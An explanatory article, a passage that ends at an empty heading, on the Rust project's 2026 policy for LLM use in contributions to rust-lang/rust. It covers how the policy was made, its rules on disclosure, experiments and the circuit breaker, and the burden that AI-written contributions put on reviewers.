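# The debate among Rust contributors over the rust-lang/rust LLM policy

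## What is the rust-lang/rust repository and who sets its rules?

Rust is a programming language for software that has to be fast and reliable, from web servers to parts of operating systems. In 2026 five of the teams that maintain it (compiler, libs, types, rustdoc and bootstrap) adopted a policy for its main repository, rust-lang/rust. The policy covers the use of large language models (LLMs), AI systems that generate text and code, in contributions. Contributors may ask an LLM to explain, analyse or check, but they may submit LLM-written code only under strict conditions. Jynn Nelson, who had written the first version of the policy, announced its adoption on 5 August in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (2026).

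A repository stores source code and the history of every change to it. The rust-lang/rust repository, on the code-hosting site GitHub, contains the Rust compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions a processor can run. It also contains several tools and the standard library, which provides ready-made code for common tasks such as handling text and opening files. The team names roughly match these contents. The libs team maintains the standard library, the rustdoc team the tool that turns comments in source code into documentation, and the bootstrap team the machinery that builds the compiler. The types team maintains the rules the compiler uses to check what kind of data each part of a program handles.

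Every program written in Rust depends on code from the rust-lang/rust repository, so an error there can harm people who run any of those programs. *AI Can No Longer Rampage Through Rust's Code Repo* (2026), an article on the trade site It's FOSS, gives this as the reason moderating the repository is so important.

The worst errors break soundness, the guarantee that safe Rust code cannot cause undefined behaviour. If a program has undefined behaviour, the language does not specify what happens next, and the program may crash, corrupt its own memory or let an attacker in. Programmers must use the keyword `unsafe` to mark operations that the compiler cannot check, and the compiler is responsible for preventing undefined behaviour in all other code.

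The Rust Project's *T-compiler Meeting Agenda 2025-08-28* (2025) includes an example of the guarantee failing. A program with no `unsafe` code passed a reference to an object where the receiving code expected a more general kind of object, which is a common practice. The program crashed with a segmentation fault, the signal an operating system uses to stop a program that tries to access memory it isn't allowed to use. The cause was a bug in the compiler, and the compiler team gave it top priority.

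The checks that protect ordinary Rust code can also miss bugs in the compiler. The contributor scottmcm, a member of the language and compiler teams, explained this in *Perspectives on use of AI*, the Rust Project's February 2026 collection of members' views. A change to the compiler can be free of undefined behaviour itself and still cause "catastrophic miscompilations", in which the compiler turns a correct program into machine code that does something else.

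### From pull request to merge

Nearly every change to Rust starts as a pull request (PR), a proposed change that a reviewer must approve. Under the Rust Project's contributor guide, a contributor makes a personal copy of the repository, changes the code there, and then opens a PR. Before starting a large compiler change, the contributor should talk to the compiler team and try to split the work into pieces that a person can review one at a time. A bot alerts the relevant teams based on which files the PR changes.

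The PR then needs a reviewer. The author can pick one by writing "r?" and a username; otherwise a bot assigns someone from a rotation of people who have signed up. In *Code review in the Rust compiler* (2024), Nicholas Nethercote counted 15 members of the compiler team and another 28 regular contributors with authority to approve changes to the compiler. People are invited to join either group after a long period of productive work. Reviewers keep to the areas they know, and nobody knows the whole compiler, so a given PR can have very few suitable reviewers. Jieyou Xu, who joined the rotation in April 2024, described being unfamiliar with many parts of the compiler in the blog post *A ferrisClueless reviewer*.

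The reviewer reads the change, asks questions and requests corrections, often over several rounds. Reviewers look for bugs, but much of the work, in Nelson's account, is deciding whether the change is a good idea and whether its approach will suit the code in future. Once satisfied, the reviewer writes "r+", and a bot named bors merges the change. Under the compiler team's *Review policies*, a merged PR that causes a meaningful regression, breaking something that used to work, should be reverted until someone fixes it.

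On the day of the announcement, 1,281 PRs were open. Nelson wrote that Rust had long had more people willing to write code than to review it, and that LLMs had made the shortage of reviewers worse.

### How Rust makes decisions

Rust has no "benevolent dictator", a person, usually the founder, who can settle arguments by decree in some open-source projects. Instead, it is governed by teams that are each responsible for their own area and decide by consensus. Nelson said this is why Rust neither banned LLMs outright nor allowed every use that seemed helpful, because nobody could impose either answer.

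Consensus has a fairly exact meaning here. The Rust Project's *Proposals, Approvals and Stabilization* describes the compiler team's procedures, under which a proposal takes one of three forms, depending on how significant it is.

| Form | Typical use | How the team approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Pull request (PR) | A small change that comes with its code | One reviewer's "r+", or a final comment period |
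| Major change proposal (MCP) | A large internal rewrite, or a minor team policy | A second team member's endorsement and normally ten days for objections, or a final comment period |
| Request for comments (RFC) | A significant change, or a major team policy | A final comment period only |

The final comment period (FCP) is a demanding process. A team member starts it, which creates a checklist of the people who must sign off. Once enough of them have done so, a ten-day wait follows. The newsletter *This Week in Rust* (2026) announces these periods so that outsiders can comment in time. Team members can also register a formal "concern", which stops the process while it remains open. If people disagree about whether someone has answered a concern, the experts in that area try to agree, and the team's leads decide if they cannot.

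One unresolved serious objection can therefore block a proposal that a large majority supports. The system suits technical questions, where an objector can usually point to a flaw that someone can fix. It works more slowly when the disagreement is about values, and more slowly still across teams. The LLM policy needed the agreement of several teams, and a tally posted in the discussion under the draft on 24 May 2026 lists 30 different people in four of those teams. Nelson called this kind of requirement a "nightmare".

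The Leadership Council and the moderation team both work across team boundaries. The council, made up of team representatives, handles matters that affect the whole project. It can dissolve the LLM policy on evidence that the policy is doing active harm, and it was considering a dedicated group for LLM rules when Nelson made the announcement. The moderation team applies the Code of Conduct and deals with contributors who break it, so it does much of the work of enforcing any rule about AI. The Rust Foundation is a separate organisation, and its *Internal AI Usage Policy* (2026) covers its own staff and contractors but does not bind people who contribute to the Rust Project.

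Most of the discussion happens on Zulip, a chat service, and part of it is open only to project members, so the public record of the debate is incomplete. The policy's draft followed more than 3,000 Zulip messages. When a reader pointed out that outsiders could not open the links to them, Nelson replied that the draft was meant mainly for members.

The finished policy is on the Rust Forge, a website where the project keeps its working rules. Nelson, whose GitHub username is jyn514, chose the site so that the teams could keep amending the policy. The draft's introduction in *Add an LLM policy for rust-lang/rust* (jyn514, 2026) calls for "a living document, not … a dead RFC". Under the adopted text, the Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy*, a major amendment requires a major change proposal (MCP) with two approvals and no concerns in each team that ratified the policy.

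The policy applies only to the teams that ratified it, and only in this repository. The language team, which decides how the Rust language is designed, did not ratify it, so that team's proposals and tracking issues are exempt even when they are in rust-lang/rust. Code brought into the repository from elsewhere is also exempt.

### From the first rule to the August announcement

The compiler team had its own rule a year earlier. The Zulip thread about it was titled "Reject low-effort AI-generated PRs", but the proposal had a broader name, "Empower reviewers to reject burdensome PRs". It was in its final comment period by early July 2025, when the Rust Project's *T-compiler Meeting Agenda 2025-07-03* (2025) listed a concern that the team should wait for some discussions to settle. The proposal was still in that period on 21 August, and the team's agenda listed it as accepted a week later.

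The Rust Project's draft *Proposal* blamed generative AI for a rise in plausible-looking contributions that the team could not accept, while granting that people had produced such PRs without any help. Its warning signs had to do with the work itself:

- needlessly long descriptions or replies;
- code that contradicts itself or has nothing to do with its stated purpose;
- a clear misunderstanding of what the existing code does, or of what the new code does.

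A reviewer who encountered these could ask the author to rework the PR or shorten its description, or could close the PR without defending the decision at length. Jieyou Xu, who co-wrote the rule, later said there had been too many such PRs to explain each rejection nicely.

The team resolved a list of objections before accepting the proposal. One objector wanted to be sure that the wording did not discourage using AI tools as an aid. Another wanted a disclosure requirement dropped, and the text does not require disclosure of AI use. A year later, disclosure was among the central duties of the new policy. The 2025 rule belonged to one team, although library maintainers sometimes cited it. Nelson described enforcement before August 2026 as inconsistent and said that new contributors could not find the rules.

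On 6 February 2026 the project began gathering members' views on AI in a shared document. It was open only to team members, people who had contributed code or written RFCs, and anyone with a "serious intent" to start contributing. Writers could ask one of two organisers to post anonymously for them, though every entry in the saved copy carries a name or username. The 35 entries range from a few lines to several pages, and many of the arguments in later sections come from them.

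Around 27 February, Niko Matsakis, co-lead of the language design team, finished a summary titled *Diverse perspectives on AI from Rust contributors and maintainers* under his username, nikomatsakis. He warned readers not to treat the comments as "the Rust project's view", because the project had no such view. He also drew on remarks from outside the document, so a few people he quotes have no entry in it.

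It would be a mistake to tally the opinions in this material, because nobody held a vote, drew a sample or set a common question. Some people wrote about AI in Rust's own repositories, some about AI in society, and many about both without distinguishing them. The writers volunteered, which favours those with strong feelings. Fifteen of the 35 list the compiler team among their affiliations, so people close to one very busy review queue are heavily represented. The entries also influenced one another. Several mostly agree with earlier ones, and the contributor TC, a member of the language team and the Leadership Council, added a postscript after reading what others had written.

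Matsakis received messages from contributors who were reluctant to discuss their use of AI publicly on Zulip. Others told him privately that pressure from their employers made them reluctant to criticise AI. It is hard to guess which group was larger.

The document is a good record of the arguments experienced contributors made and what they had seen in their own work. Its judgments about the quality of AI-written code, however, apply to the models of that time. TC remarked even then that the models had changed a great deal in the previous two or three months, and they have kept changing since. The ethical objections become outdated more slowly, because most of them never depended on how good the code was.

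The attempt to agree on rules for the whole project went on for more than a month with little progress. On 17 April Nelson opened the draft for rust-lang/rust alone, explaining that having something was better than continuing to decide case by case. The draft went through the same process as any other PR, including a bot that picked its reviewer, Jieyou Xu, at random from four candidates.

On 4 May, clarfonthey (2026) opened a competing RFC, *Project-wide LLM policy*, to cover every repository in the rust-lang organisation on GitHub. Clar Fon, the contributor behind that username, belonged to no team and had written one of the sharpest condemnations of AI in the February document. The text of the RFC (2026) called for a "strict policy" that would minimise harm from LLMs by reducing both their use and their control over the project. Nelson also still thought that Rust would benefit from a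 project-wide policy, but the policy Nelson announced in August covered a single repository. Its text was already in the Forge by then, and the project opened a public thread, *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*, for comments on it.

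## What does the August 2026 policy allow and forbid?

The Rust Project's policy opens with a rule of thumb. Contributors may use an LLM to answer questions, analyse, distil, refine, check, suggest and review, but "not to create." The rest of the policy lists which uses are allowed freely, which require disclosure, and which are banned.

The policy allows almost any use of an LLM if only the contributor sees the output, but its rules become strict once other people have to read it. For uses that appear on none of the policy's lists, personal use is probably fine, while showing LLM output to someone who did not ask for it probably is not. Anyone who relies on LLM output for a decision that affects other people must disclose that.

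### Private use

A contributor may ask an LLM how part of the compiler works, have it summarise a long discussion, get its opinion on a draft, or use it to write a small tool for personal use. None of this requires disclosure. But the summary has to stay private, because posting it would show other people LLM text.

A contributor may also ask an LLM for several possible fixes for a bug, study them, and write a fix from scratch in their own style. The result counts as the contributor's own work. This is probably the most permissive rule in the policy, since the idea behind the fix can come entirely from the LLM.

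The policy treats public PRs opened only for experiments almost like private use. A contributor may open a PR containing LLM-written code just to run Rust testing services that only work on PRs, provided the PR's title or labels clearly mark it as an experiment that nobody needs to review. These services include crater, which builds a huge number of published Rust packages with a modified compiler to see which ones break, and perf, which measures whether a change makes the compiler slower. The policy recommends disclosing the LLM use so that nobody picks up the draft later without knowing where it came from, but requires disclosure only once the PR loses its experimental marking.

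### What an LLM may not write or decide

Nobody may use a personal account to post comments that an LLM originally wrote. The ban also covers issue reports, PR descriptions, and audio or video that an LLM scripted. People may quote an LLM if they mark the quotation clearly, but the rest of the comment has to stand on its own.

A similar ban applies to documentation, including some comments in the source code. It covers doc comments, from which rustdoc builds the public documentation, and safety comments, which explain why a piece of `unsafe` code is safe. It also covers ordinary comments of several paragraphs, but apparently not brief ones.

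The documentation ban includes diagnostics, the errors and warnings the compiler shows programmers. The experimental rules for code allow an LLM to help with the logic that decides when a message appears, but a person has to write the message itself.

The policy also forbids teams from adopting a process that people need an LLM to carry out. For example, a team may not use `AGENTS.md`, a file that coding agents read for instructions, as the only place it explains where tests belong. People must write documentation for other people first, and the version for LLMs may only summarise it.

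Teams also may not treat an LLM's review as enough to merge or reject a change. They may accept some code without any review or require a person to review it, but an LLM's approval can't replace that person's. It also can't replace the author's own review, which authors must do before posting their code and again after each change.

### "Originally created by an LLM"

Several of these rules depend on the phrase "originally created by an LLM", which covers any text that an LLM generated, even if a person edited it afterwards. In the policy's words, "No amount of editing can change how it was originally created".

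The policy bases this rule on the idea that the first draft sets a text's style, which later editing rarely removes. A contributor who has an LLM draft a PR description therefore breaks the rule even if they rework every sentence, but they may read the draft, close it and write a new description. In principle, both methods could produce identical text. The policy refers readers to the essay "What Colour are your bits?", about how the law can treat identical data differently depending on where it came from.

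Whether an LLM produced the text also matters more than which tool was used, so output from a chat window and an editor's auto-completion count equally. When the new rules came out, a reader in the thread *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy* asked about auto-completion and about dictation software that uses an LLM to correct misheard words. The policy addresses auto-completion by noting that most of it is trivial, but it does not mention dictation.

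### Uses that require disclosure

A change counts as "trivial" only if there is no other way to write it, or if all the other ways are nearly identical. Fixing a typo, correcting a link and replacing a word with a synonym all qualify. So does copying out the type signatures that a trait requires. A trait is a set of operations that a type can support, and a programmer who adds that support must declare each operation as the trait defines it, so there is hardly any choice in how to write the signatures.

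Size is therefore a poor guide to what is trivial. A one-line fix to the compiler's logic is not trivial if it has several plausible versions. Contributors may use an LLM for trivial changes to code or prose, but they must disclose it. Taken literally, the disclosure requirement also covers auto-completed text. The policy also advises caution about PRs that contain only trivial changes.

The policy also allows machine translation. Posting the original message with the translation is safest, because a reader who knows the language can then catch mistakes. Posting only the translation is allowed but discouraged. Nelson added that contributors do not have to write in English.

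People may also use LLMs to look for bugs in existing code and in PRs under review, as long as they verify the findings themselves. The policy refers them to the project's guidelines for fuzzers, which are programs that feed software large amounts of generated input to make it fail.

Review bots, which post an LLM's comments on PRs, face more conditions:

- a maintainer must approve the bot once, though not each review;
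- the bot needs its own account, clearly marked as an LLM;
- any user must be able to block that account;
- an author only has to act on a bot's comment if a human reviewer endorses it.

The last condition makes reviewers responsible for the analysis. They cannot blame the bot if they pass on a mistaken comment, just as authors cannot blame an LLM for faulty code.

*Reviewing with LLMs*, part of the Rust Project's guide to compiler development, recommends having an LLM configure a linter instead of asking the LLM to find suspicious patterns in code. A linter is a conventional program that finds these patterns. It is cheaper to run, and people who avoid LLMs can use it too.

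The Rust Project's companion page for authors, *Writing LLM-created code*, explains what a disclosure should contain. Reviewers want to know how much the LLM did and for what purpose, and especially whether it came up with the idea or only carried it out. They don't care which model it was. In one of the page's good examples, an author wrote three commits by hand and had an LLM review them. The LLM flagged a data field that was no longer used, and the author removed it by hand. The bad examples are the lines that coding tools add automatically to name themselves as the generator or co-author.

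The good example discloses more than the policy requires, since a private review doesn't need to be disclosed. Authors must write the disclosure themselves, though they may ask an LLM to check it privately.

In the announcement, Nelson promised a PR template with a question about LLM use, and the Rust Project had two versions within a month. In one, authors tick a box to state whether they used an LLM to create a change. In the other, the Project asks for a written disclosure if an LLM generated any part of the PR, including its description, even though the policy bans LLM-created descriptions whether or not authors disclose them. The second version also includes instructions for keeping a disclosure out of the repository's permanent history.

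### The experiment with LLM-written code

Substantial LLM-written code can enter the repository only through what the policy calls an experiment. A contributor may submit such code with disclosure if the change is "pre-arranged, non-critical, high-quality, well-tested, and well-reviewed", terms that the policy defines individually.

A change is pre-arranged if a reviewer has agreed in advance to review an LLM-created PR. That same person must then review the PR, so it isn't enough for someone on the team to say the idea sounds good. No reviewer has to volunteer. Contributors who don't know whom to ask can go to the #llm-mentoring channel on Zulip, where their first message should describe their experience and the problem they want to work on. They may start coding before they find a reviewer, but they should keep the work in their own copy of the repository and post a link to it. Opening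 a PR with no reviewer assigned is allowed but discouraged.

A change is "non-critical" if it is extremely unlikely to damage soundness. The policy's examples of probably acceptable targets are the internal tools `tidy` (which checks the source code for style and consistency), `x setup` (which prepares a developer's working copy) and `linkchecker` (which looks for broken links). Areas that are probably off limits include the trait system, the query system (which organises and caches the compiler's calculations) and the code that builds MIR (a simplified form of the program that the compiler uses for analysis and optimisation).

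Many parts of the repository lie between these extremes. For doubtful cases, the Rust Project's guide for reviewers suggests refusing LLM-written code in parts of the compiler where "wrong code does not look wrong". This test is useful because reviewers stop bad changes mainly by noticing them. The guide acknowledges that almost all of the compiler matters for soundness, but says much of the repository is not the compiler. It lists the standard library among these other areas, but the standard library also contains plenty of `unsafe` code, so reviewers there still have to use their judgement.

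To count as high quality, LLM-created code must meet at least the same standard as any other code. The Rust Project's guide for authors recommends working on one PR at a time and making the smallest change that fixes the problem. It also warns against needless abstractions and against code that preserves compatibility with older internal interfaces. The compiler's internals can change freely, so compatibility code only adds clutter.

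The policy requires more thorough testing for LLM-written code than for code that people write. The tests must cover every edge case that either the author or the reviewer can think of, on the grounds that LLMs make tests easier to write. If that part of the repository has no test suite, the author must create one or close the PR. When the change fixes a bug, the author should confirm that the test fails before the change and passes after it, because a test that passes both times doesn't show that the fix did anything.

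"Well-reviewed" means that the author and the reviewer both commit to understanding the code fully. The guide lists questions for authors to ask themselves before they open the PR: what caused the bug, why this is the right fix, which behaviour stays the same, and what they are still unsure about. Authors can start by asking an LLM for the answers, but they must be able to explain the change themselves. The guide says that uncertainty is fine and that reviewers would rather help than untangle a wrong guess.

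The non-critical condition has two exceptions. Members of rust-lang, the project's GitHub organisation, may submit LLM-written changes to critical code, though the policy strongly discourages it because LLMs are good at producing plausible code and soundness is hard to test. PRs written before the policy took effect are also exempt from this condition, but not from the others.

Every PR in the experiment gets the label `ai-assisted`, and a notice goes to a private Zulip channel open to all members of the organisation. Members can discuss there whether a PR meets the rules, but they are supposed to keep technical discussion in public and avoid speculating about an author's effort or intentions. The channel is meant to gather information about whether people are doing useful things with LLMs, whether they are learning, and whether they come back to contribute again.

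This arrangement is hard to reconcile with "But not to create", since an LLM does create the code in these PRs. The policy introduces its summary as a rough guide, and Nelson's announcement more accurately describes creation as "heavily restricted". The summary is nearly exact for comments, documentation and diagnostics, but for code it applies unless a reviewer volunteers and the author meets the other conditions. The policy says the experiment should inform later rules and not become permanent, but sets no end date.

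### Instructions for coding agents

By the end of August the repository also had rules for coding agents, LLM-based programs that can edit files and run commands by themselves. The Rust Project's *Agent instructions* are stricter than the policy in several places. An agent may not edit anything until its user names a person who has agreed to review the change, unless the edit is a temporary aid that the user will never submit. Before fixing a bug, the agent must find or write a test, run it and confirm that it fails.

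The agent must also refuse to write text that the policy bans. It may explain what a PR description needs to cover, but it may not offer wording the user could paste in. Before it pushes any code, it must ask the user to confirm that they have read the whole change, understand it and have tested it. The document can set stricter rules for agents, but it cannot impose new duties on people or permit anything that the rules for people forbid.

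### Three cases

Suppose a newcomer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in `linkchecker`, and the agent produces a fix, a test and a doc comment. The fix probably counts as non-critical because `linkchecker` is an internal tool, but the newcomer still can't send it to the normal review queue. They must first find a willing reviewer, probably through #llm-mentoring, and make sure they can explain the code. They must also rewrite the doc comment from scratch, since editing the agent's version isn't enough, and write the PR description and the disclosure themselves.

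If the newcomer skips the search for a reviewer, whoever receives the PR can close it. The guide for reviewers includes a message asking the author not to reopen the PR until a project member has volunteered to review it. The guide for authors asks people not to use LLMs on issues labeled `E-easy`, because the project reserves those for people to solve by writing the code themselves. If the fix affected soundness, the reviewer would have to close the PR even if the newcomer had done everything else correctly.

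The newcomer can also study the agent's fix and then write their own from scratch. That PR can go through the normal queue.

In the second case, an experienced member of the rust-lang organisation wants to use an LLM to change the trait system. The compiler uses this code to decide which operations a type supports, so a mistake could make the compiler accept an unsound program. The policy lists the trait system as an area that is probably too critical for the experiment, but the exception for members allows the change. The member still needs a reviewer who agreed in advance, thorough tests, a disclosure and the `ai-assisted` label, and both the member and the reviewer must fully understand the change.

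The supporting documents describe this exception differently from the policy, which extends it to every member of the organisation. The guide for reviewers limits it to members with experience in the relevant area and requires reviewers to close anyone else's PR. The guide for authors simply tells people to write soundness-critical code themselves. The member in this example has the right experience and so satisfies the guide for reviewers, but a member who usually works on the website would satisfy the policy but not that guide. Nelson's announcement calls the policy "canonical", which suggests that the policy's wording should prevail.

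A coding agent that follows the Rust Project's document for agents would not write the change in any case, because the document lists trait solving as soundness-sensitive and has no exception for members. The agent could write a failing test and report the result, but would then have to stop and send the user to #llm-mentoring.

The third person has no code to submit. While using an LLM to examine the standard library, they find a function that seems to return the wrong answer for an empty list. They must verify the bug personally, for example by running a short program that triggers it. They then write the report in their own words and disclose that an LLM helped find the problem. They can include useful parts of the LLM's explanation as marked quotations, but the report has to make sense without them. They don't need a reviewer or anyone's permission to file the report. If they later submit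 an LLM-written fix, the experiment's conditions apply to that PR.

### The circuit breaker

The circuit breaker guards against LLM-created PRs dominating the repository, even if each one meets these conditions. If more than half of the PRs merged in a six-week window are LLM-created, no more of them may be merged until the share drops below 50% and at least ten days have passed. Six weeks is the length of Rust's release cycle, and ten days is the waiting period in an FCP.

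For example, if reviewers merged 21 PRs a day, 11 of them LLM-created, they would merge 882 PRs over six weeks. Of those, 462, or about 52%, would be LLM-created, so the circuit breaker would trip. The policy does not specify how the window moves, but the natural reading is that it always covers the latest 42 days.

During the pause, reviewers keep merging 10 other PRs a day. Each day, 11 old LLM-created merges drop out of the window and no new ones replace them. After four days, the window contains 418 LLM-created merges and 420 others, so the LLM-created share is just under half. The pause must last at least ten days, so it continues, and by the end the share is about 46%.

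With a higher share, the minimum makes no difference. Suppose 14 of the 21 daily merges, or two thirds, are LLM-created. The window then starts with 588 LLM-created merges and 294 others, and the LLM-created share does not fall below half until the 22nd day. If LLM-created PRs then resume merging at the old rate, the circuit breaker trips again after another 22 days. Over the long run, LLM-created PRs would merge for about three weeks, then pause for about three weeks, and would make up about half of all merges.

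The limit applies only to merges, so authors can keep preparing changes during a pause and reviewers can keep reading them. The pause is meant for discussing how the experiment is going and whether contributors who avoid LLMs still have a place in the project. The policy strongly suggests automating the circuit breaker, so that nobody has to decide when to enforce it and face resentment for doing so.

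### Where the policy stops

The policy can cover only part of a piece of work. For example, it does not cover the name of a compiler lint, which is a check that warns programmers about questionable code. The warning that the lint displays is a diagnostic, so a person must write it. The policy also exempts the style guide, the language team's documentation, and reports proposing to make a language feature permanent. Cargo, which manages Rust packages, and Clippy, Rust's main linter, have their own repositories and can set their own rules.

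### Penalties

Under the policy, only dishonesty about LLM use violates the Code of Conduct. Contributors who deliberately misrepresent their LLM use first get a warning, and repeated violations may lead to a ban. Reviewers and moderators decide how to handle other violations of the policy. For a small violation, the policy recommends telling the author exactly what to fix before the review can continue. It recommends closing the PR if the violation is serious or if the PR is "extractive", meaning that it takes more of the maintainers' time than it is worth.

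A contributor who openly submits an LLM-written doc comment is therefore in much less trouble than one who submits a good fix and lies about its origin. The policy acknowledges that many of its clauses are unenforceable. It aims instead to remove plausible deniability, so that someone who conceals an LLM's role can't later claim they didn't know they had to mention it.

Reviewers have no duty to investigate whether an author used an LLM. The Rust Project's guide lets them close a PR if an LLM obviously wrote it and the author did not disclose this. It gives a few signs, such as a description that does not match the code or that emphasizes useless tests the author ran. Writing style is not evidence, and the policy warns that people who write in a second language, neurodivergent people and people who over-explain are the most likely to be falsely accused. A reviewer who is still suspicious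 after an author denies using an LLM should report the PR privately to the moderators, who also want to hear about cases that turn out to be innocent.

Contributors may not harass anyone for using an LLM, even if that person has broken the policy. A reviewer can close a PR and explain why, but the Code of Conduct still protects the PR's author.

### How the rules can change

Correcting a typo in the policy takes only an ordinary PR approval, while adding or cancelling a rule needs the agreement of all five teams through MCPs. Changes to the guides for authors and reviewers have no special requirements, so maintainers can revise them much more easily. Several of the strictest instructions, including the one about `E-easy` issues, appear only in those guides.

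The five teams can dissolve the policy through an FCP, and the Leadership Council can dissolve it if there is evidence of harm. The council can also change the amendment procedure if it proves unworkable.

The August policy also gives precedence to any rules set by a future project-wide body. In June 2026 Oli Scherer, who represents the moderation team on the council, proposed a committee of four or five people with different views on LLMs. According to the Rust Project's *Program management update* (2026), the council would give it the power to write and edit a policy for the whole project. Its members would have to be able to make progress despite disagreeing, and everyone in the project should feel comfortable approaching at least one of them.

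By late November, the Rust Project's *Leadership council* page listed an "LLM policy team", a group of maintainers the council had selected to work on the project's LLM policies. Any project-wide rules from this team would override the August text without separate votes by the five teams that had adopted it.

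## What burden did AI-written contributions put on reviewers?

In early 2026, Rust contributors who used AI every day and contributors who refused to use it both complained that strangers were sending in code and bug reports they did not understand, and that maintainers had to spend their own time finding that out. In the Rust Project's February document, Kobzol, a Leadership Council member who uses a coding agent for routine work, called it "incredibly annoying" to deal with people who pass on LLM output without reading it. gmarcosb, a Google engineer who offered to set up LLM reviews for Rust, called AI slop, the contributors' term for AI output submitted with little or no checking, "the worst". Zalathar, who works on the compiler and its build system, compared the effect to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone sends a server so many requests that it can't answer the real ones.

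### How cheap code moves work to the reviewer

Writing a compiler change used to take much longer than reading one. The author had to find the relevant code, learn why it behaved as it did, choose a fix and test it. Many people who couldn't do this gave up before they opened a PR, so the difficulty of writing code limited how much of it reached reviewers.

Suppose a bug fix used to take its author a day and its reviewer an hour. With an LLM, the author might have a plausible fix in ten minutes. The reviewer's job is much the same as before if the author then studies and tests the fix. But if the author submits it right away, the reviewer has to do the work the author skipped, such as finding the real cause of the bug, while the author is free to submit another fix.

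Better models do not necessarily make reviewing easier. Benno Lossin, who works on Rust support in the Linux kernel, wrote in February that until two or three months earlier, reviewers could see at a glance that LLM output was useless. It had since improved enough that finding the mistakes took real effort, which Lossin considered worse. In the same document, scottmcm reported "way too many PRs" that claimed to fix something and didn't, and called the lack of review capacity the greatest threat to the project.

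Even when the code is correct, a reviewer still has most of the work to do, because, as Nelson put it, "reviewing is made of decisions". For example, if a PR adds a new compiler option with clean code and passing tests, the reviewer still has to decide whether Rust should have the option, whether it will interfere with a planned rewrite, and who will maintain it in five years. The author can help with these questions only if they have thought about them.

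TC, though enthusiastic about AI, reached a similar conclusion. TC argued that maintainers can run the same models themselves, so a contributor who adds no understanding gives them nothing they couldn't already get, and thought this caused much of the frustration. Jieyou Xu, a compiler reviewer and moderator, recommended a rule from LLVM, the compiler toolkit that Rust uses to produce machine code: the benefit of a contribution should outweigh the time reviewers spend on it.

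### What the 1,281 open pull requests show

The announcement's figure of 1,281 open PRs is good evidence that finished and half-finished work was piling up, but it does not separate LLM-written PRs from others. Nelson's only figure for LLM-written PRs was "dozens".

Rust was also short of reviewers before LLMs became a problem. Nelson's earlier blog post *the rust project has a burnout problem* describes a maintainer who has too many PRs to review, doesn't trust anyone else to review them, and hasn't touched their own projects in weeks.

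An open PR isn't necessarily waiting for a reviewer, either. In mid-November 2026 the Rust Project's merge-queue page listed 1,485 PRs, about 200 more than Nelson's figure in August. Of these, 54 were already queued to merge. Others had titles such as "[do not merge] CI experiments", and several had been open for years, judging by their low numbers. Morrison, Dillies and Rothgang (2024) discussed a similar backlog in the community around Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Of about 1,000 open PRs there, roughly 200 were ready for review. The rest included about 230 waiting for their authors, 230 unfinished drafts and 150 that depended on other PRs.

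The total can also stay flat while the workload grows, if reviewers speed up to match new arrivals. In *my rust contributions in 2025* (2026), Kobzol reported reviewing 976 PRs that year, up from 421 in 2024. About three quarters were for the Rust Project. Kobzol did not attribute the increase to AI, but few volunteers could more than double their reviewing again. Reviewers can limit how many PRs they are assigned, according to the Rust Project's *Review queue tracking*, but someone else still has to review the PRs they don't take.

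### The lost signal of effort

Reviewers used to take a polished PR as a sign that its author had worked hard, understood the code and might stay. Nelson listed three habits Rust had built on this assumption. Reviewers were reluctant to close PRs, were willing to rethink a design during review, and treated a PR as a request to join the community and learn.

Reviewers spend a lot of time on newcomers partly to train them, in the hope that some will become reviewers, as Ralf Jung, who works on the rules for `unsafe` code, explained in the Rust Project's document. If anyone can produce a polished PR in minutes, reviewers can no longer tell which newcomers to spend that time on. This was the main concern for lcnr, a member of the types and compiler teams, who said that LLMs "break nearly all of our current ways to detect effort", so the project spends its reviewing and mentoring time on the wrong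 people.

LLMs can also make it harder for reviewers to tell what a contributor misunderstands. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026), a study of how open-source projects were coping with AI contributions, reports that one mentor told a mailing list that patches used to reveal what a newcomer was confused about, and that LLMs now hid this confusion. The Rust contributor Boxy described the reverse problem in remarks that Matsakis quoted. A reader can wrongly infer from an LLM-written description that the author has a particular misunderstanding, when the author just didn't write the text.

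AI-written contributions also hurt newcomers who do their own work. The moderator apiraino described reviewers wondering whether a clumsy PR was AI slop or the work of someone new to the project. Zalathar added that most authors conceal their use of AI, and that reviewers can't assume good faith forever.

Two of the critics themselves pointed out a bias in these accounts. Jieyou Xu wrote that a reviewer shouldn't be able to tell when someone has used AI responsibly, because that person will have corrected the output. Jayan Sunil, of the triage team, called this a form of survivorship bias, since people notice AI mainly when someone uses it badly. Reviewers' experience is therefore weak evidence of how often AI-assisted work is bad, but much better evidence of the burden bad work puts on them. Sunil argued that the cases people notice are usually the ones that cause the trouble.

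### What reviewers encountered

Reviewers were most annoyed when they asked an author why a change was correct and the author pasted the question into an LLM and pasted the answer back. Jieyou Xu named this relaying as the biggest factor pushing them towards burnout. Jung pointed out that the reviewer is then in effect operating a coding agent, "but with a terrible UI", and isn't training anyone. Nelson called it a breach of trust, because reviewers assume they are talking to a person who wants to do their best work.

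Some PRs had very long descriptions for a typo correction. Others listed "Verification: git diff --check" as proof of testing, but that command looks for stray spaces and leftover merge markers and doesn't test whether the code works.

Nelson also described people proposing risky MIR optimisations as their first PR. MIR optimisations are one of the areas where scottmcm feared silent miscompilations. Few reviewers know the code well, and a first-time author has no earlier work for them to judge by.

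Jubilee Young, of the compiler team, gave the most detailed account of a single case, the bug report rust#151868. The reporter had used Bazel, a build tool that the project doesn't directly support, and left out the files and commands needed to reproduce the error. The report instead contained an LLM's analysis of the compiler output, so condensed that nobody could work back to the original problem. It also notified several uninvolved people.

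When Young and others asked for the missing information, the reporter berated them for not using an LLM to reproduce the bug, which would supposedly have taken 30 seconds. A moderator stepped in. The reporter then opened a second issue, rust#152150, and boasted of fixing the bug in a private copy of the compiler, without mentioning any tests. The moderators had to act again. This account comes from Young, who also said such defensiveness was common among people who submitted LLM-driven reports.

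Some of the extra work came from people acting in good faith. In rust#152315, which apiraino cited, people who didn't speak English used an LLM to translate, and the result read like slop. Jieyou Xu preferred to receive such reports in the writer's own language.

Moderators said the volume of AI-written contributions rose sharply in early 2026. Jieyou Xu updated their entry on 20 February to say that fully AI-generated slop had become "a real drain" on reviewers and moderators. Xu blamed OpenClaw, a program that lets an LLM act on its own through a user's accounts, and MCP, a standard way of connecting LLMs to other software. With such tools, an agent can find an issue, write a patch and open a PR without anyone reading any of it. Each case also takes a moderator longer than it takes the agent because, as apiraino explained, moderators have to weigh every action and stay courteous.

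### What the measurements show

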